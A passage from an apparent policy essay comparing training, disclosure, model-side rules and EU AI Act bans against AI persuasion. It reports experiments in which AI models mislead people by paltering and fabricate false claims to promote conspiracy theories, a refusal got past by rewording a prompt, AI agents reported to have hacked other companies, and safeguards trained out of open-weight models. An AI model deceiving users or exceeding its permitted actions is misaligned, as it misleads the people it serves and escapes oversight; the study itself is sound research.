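The remaining effect came mostly from paltering, in which the AI selects true facts to mislead people. For instance, an AI promoting a theory about a secret weather programme can accurately describe cloud-seeding experiments and leave the reader to draw the wrong conclusion. A rule that requires each sentence to be accurate will not prevent this.

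An accuracy rule would probably reduce AI persuasion less in politics or sales. Almost all the conspiracy theories were false, so the AI ran short of good arguments for them once it could no longer make things up. But plenty of true facts usually support a policy proposal or a loan. In the British political experiments, telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive, so forbidding fabrication might not make it much less persuasive.

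For the last experiment, the researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence.

| Model told to promote the theory | Conversations in which it tried | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead. The 37-point gap between it and Claude Opus 4.6 is far larger than the measured effect of any lesson on AI persuasion. It also shows that a written policy guarantees little, since Anthropic's principles already prohibited Claude from manipulating people.

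A model that refuses to promote conspiracy theories may still take part in ordinary political persuasion. The British disclosure experiment used a later OpenAI model, which argued for 59 of the 60 policies without difficulty. The other policy was a flat tax that would mean "higher taxes for lower-income individuals", which the model refused to support in half of its test runs. After the researchers changed the wording to say that some of these people "may pay more tax", the model complied in all ten new runs.

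Refusals also have a drawback. The researchers used an automated fact-check and found that about 2 per cent of the theories people named were true. A model that refused to argue for anything that sounded like a conspiracy would sometimes protect a real one. A company that builds such a refusal into a popular model decides which arguments millions of people may hear, and those people can't see the decision or vote on it.

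Costello and colleagues found two more reasons for optimism. When a second conversation corrected the AI's false claims, belief fell below its original level. But the correction came immediately and people learned that the AI had misled them, which seldom happens outside an experiment. People also became much less willing to share posts supporting a theory after the AI had debunked it, but only slightly more willing, if at all, after it had promoted it.

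The experiments also suggest who most needs protection. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while people who used it often were harder to persuade. Frequent use may make people more cautious, or people who are easily persuaded may use chatbots less.

### Proof and enforcement

A ban deters companies only if they expect someone to enforce it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* noted in early 2026, a year after the Act's bans took effect, that no authority had announced any action under them. Responsibility for enforcement is also split among regulators. Under a draft Irish law, the central bank would handle financial services, the media regulator some online platforms, and the data protection authority other cases. A complaint about a shopping app that recommends loans could plausibly concern all three.

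The Commission gained its own enforcement powers over the largest AI models in August 2026. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit responsible for evaluating these models had 36 staff. The first real test of the rules, described in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), did not concern persuasion. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the EU's AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents hacked other companies, and lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. If lawyers can dispute whether the Act covers hacking, a case about one-sided product advice will not be easy.

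Manipulation is also hard to prove in an individual case. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment with e-books, a chatbot secretly promoted sponsored books, but about half of the people who then chose one would probably have done so anyway. A buyer who complained could not show that the chatbot had changed her choice.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a regulator can rely on evidence that a technique is likely to affect an average member of the target group, without proving what happened to each buyer. The regulator could demand the chatbot's instructions, or run an experiment like Salvi and colleagues' to compare the chatbot with and without them. The experiment would need skilled staff and a few thousand volunteers, and companies might update the model before the results were ready.

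A disclosure rule would be easier to enforce than a ban, because an inspector would only have to compare the notice with the chatbot's instructions, without showing that anyone was harmed. Some inspection is necessary because a disclosure depends on what the company reports and can mislead, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. If the company trained the bias into the model instead of writing it into the instructions, the comparison would miss it, so inspectors would also have to test the model's answers.

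Some persuaders are beyond the reach of these measures. Anyone can download an open-weight model, train away its safeguards and run it on their own computer. In the British political experiments, a small model that can run on a laptop became about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. The Act covers foreign companies if people in the EU use their systems' output, but an authority can't easily collect a fine from an anonymous group abroad. The Act also excludes systems used only for national security, defence or military purposes, which might include some governments' influence campaigns.

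Suppose a compulsory notice halves persuasion wherever it appears, and 60 per cent of persuasive conversations take place on services that obey the law. (The shares in this example are invented.) The notice then reduces total persuasion by 30 per cent, compared with 7 per cent in the earlier illustration for a course that 40 per cent of adults take. If the worst persuaders move to services that ignore the law, and only 20 per cent of persuasive conversations carry the notice, the reduction falls to 10 per cent. The notice reduces persuasion more than the course does in both cases, but in the second case the people who face the worst persuaders have only their own skill to protect them.

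### Does training distract from regulation?

Some behavioural scientists think that teaching people to protect themselves is inadequate and also delays measures that would work. Nick Chater and George Loewenstein gave the best-known version of this argument in *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022). They contrast the "i-frame", which attributes a social problem to individuals' mistakes, with the "s-frame", which attributes it to the rules and incentives people live under. After working in the i-frame for years, both men concluded that it had led their field astray.

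They argue that interventions aimed at individuals tend to have small effects, and that they weaken support for changing the system by suggesting that a cheap and painless solution exists. They also argue that companies that profit from the current system know this and so promote individual solutions. The oil company BP, for example, popularised the "carbon footprint", which encourages people to think of climate change as a matter of their own habits rather than of energy policy.

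The argument applies to AI persuasion. The measured effects of training are mostly modest, and a company that sells chatbots would rather pay for lessons than accept limits on what its chatbots may do. Google, which sells AI models, has helped run inoculation campaigns in Europe. Chater and Loewenstein warn about this kind of arrangement, though it doesn't show that the campaigns were a distraction or that Google meant them to be.

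There is some evidence for the claim about weaker public support. In 2019, Loewenstein and two colleagues reported experiments in which people were less likely to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a nudge that enrolled households in green energy by default. But the effect disappeared when the researchers told people how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. Telling people honestly what training can do might therefore prevent a similar effect. Nobody appears to have tested whether lessons on AI persuasion make people less supportive of regulating AI persuasion.

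People who understand how someone tried to manipulate them may well become more willing to regulate such manipulation, though the evidence is only a hint. In the British experiment, people who learned what the chatbot was trying to do wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. However, they had read a notice rather than taken a course, and they were judging one campaign rather than a law.

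Defenders of boosts can also reply that Herzog and Hertwig want training used alongside regulation and never proposed it as a substitute. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's point about control still holds, because no public authority can redesign every screen. A person may need protection before a law exists, in a country that won't pass one, or from a government that is itself manipulating people.

Training could also help regulators. Anyone can complain to the authorities about a breach of the AI Act, but people don't complain about manipulation they haven't noticed, and few of Salvi and colleagues' participants noticed the concealed promotion. If a course helped more people notice such promotion, they could report it even if they still bought the product, and an investigation could then protect customers who had never taken the course.

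These replies justify some training, but not training first and regulating later. When a known company designs the chatbot, profits from the advice and can read the instructions it gave the chatbot, it can remove the problem far more easily than its customers can learn to resist it. Chater and Loewenstein's argument is strongest in such cases and weakest against anonymous and foreign persuaders, whose systems may be beyond regulators' reach.

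### Training and AI-side measures compared

The measures also differ in how much they let the user decide. A user who has been taught a skill or given a disclosure still hears the argument and judges it herself, but she never hears an argument that the AI refuses to make. The table omits identity labels because they have shown no effect on persuasion.

| | Training | Intent disclosure | Accuracy rules and refusals in the model | Ban on harmful manipulation |
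|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | People who complete a course, whichever chatbot they use | Every user of a service that complies | Every user of that model | Cases in which a regulator can show manipulation and significant harm |
| **Durability** | Often fades within weeks; months or longer with enough practice; untested against AI | Appears in each conversation, but people may stop noticing it | Lasts until someone changes the model | Lasts as long as authorities enforce it |
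| **Cost** | From about $1 to $5 per person in the cheaper programmes, plus learners' time | Cheap to display, dearer to audit | Cheap to write as an instruction; some legitimate requests refused | Investigators, experiments and court cases |
| **Autonomy** | People choose whether and how to use the skill | People hear the argument and know its purpose | The company decides what the model will argue | Restricts the operator, not the user |
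| **Type of adversary** | Any persuader in principle, including illegal and foreign ones; weak against many true claims | Companies that report honestly or that inspectors can check | People misusing a protected model; weak against selective truths and modified models | Identifiable companies that authorities can fine |
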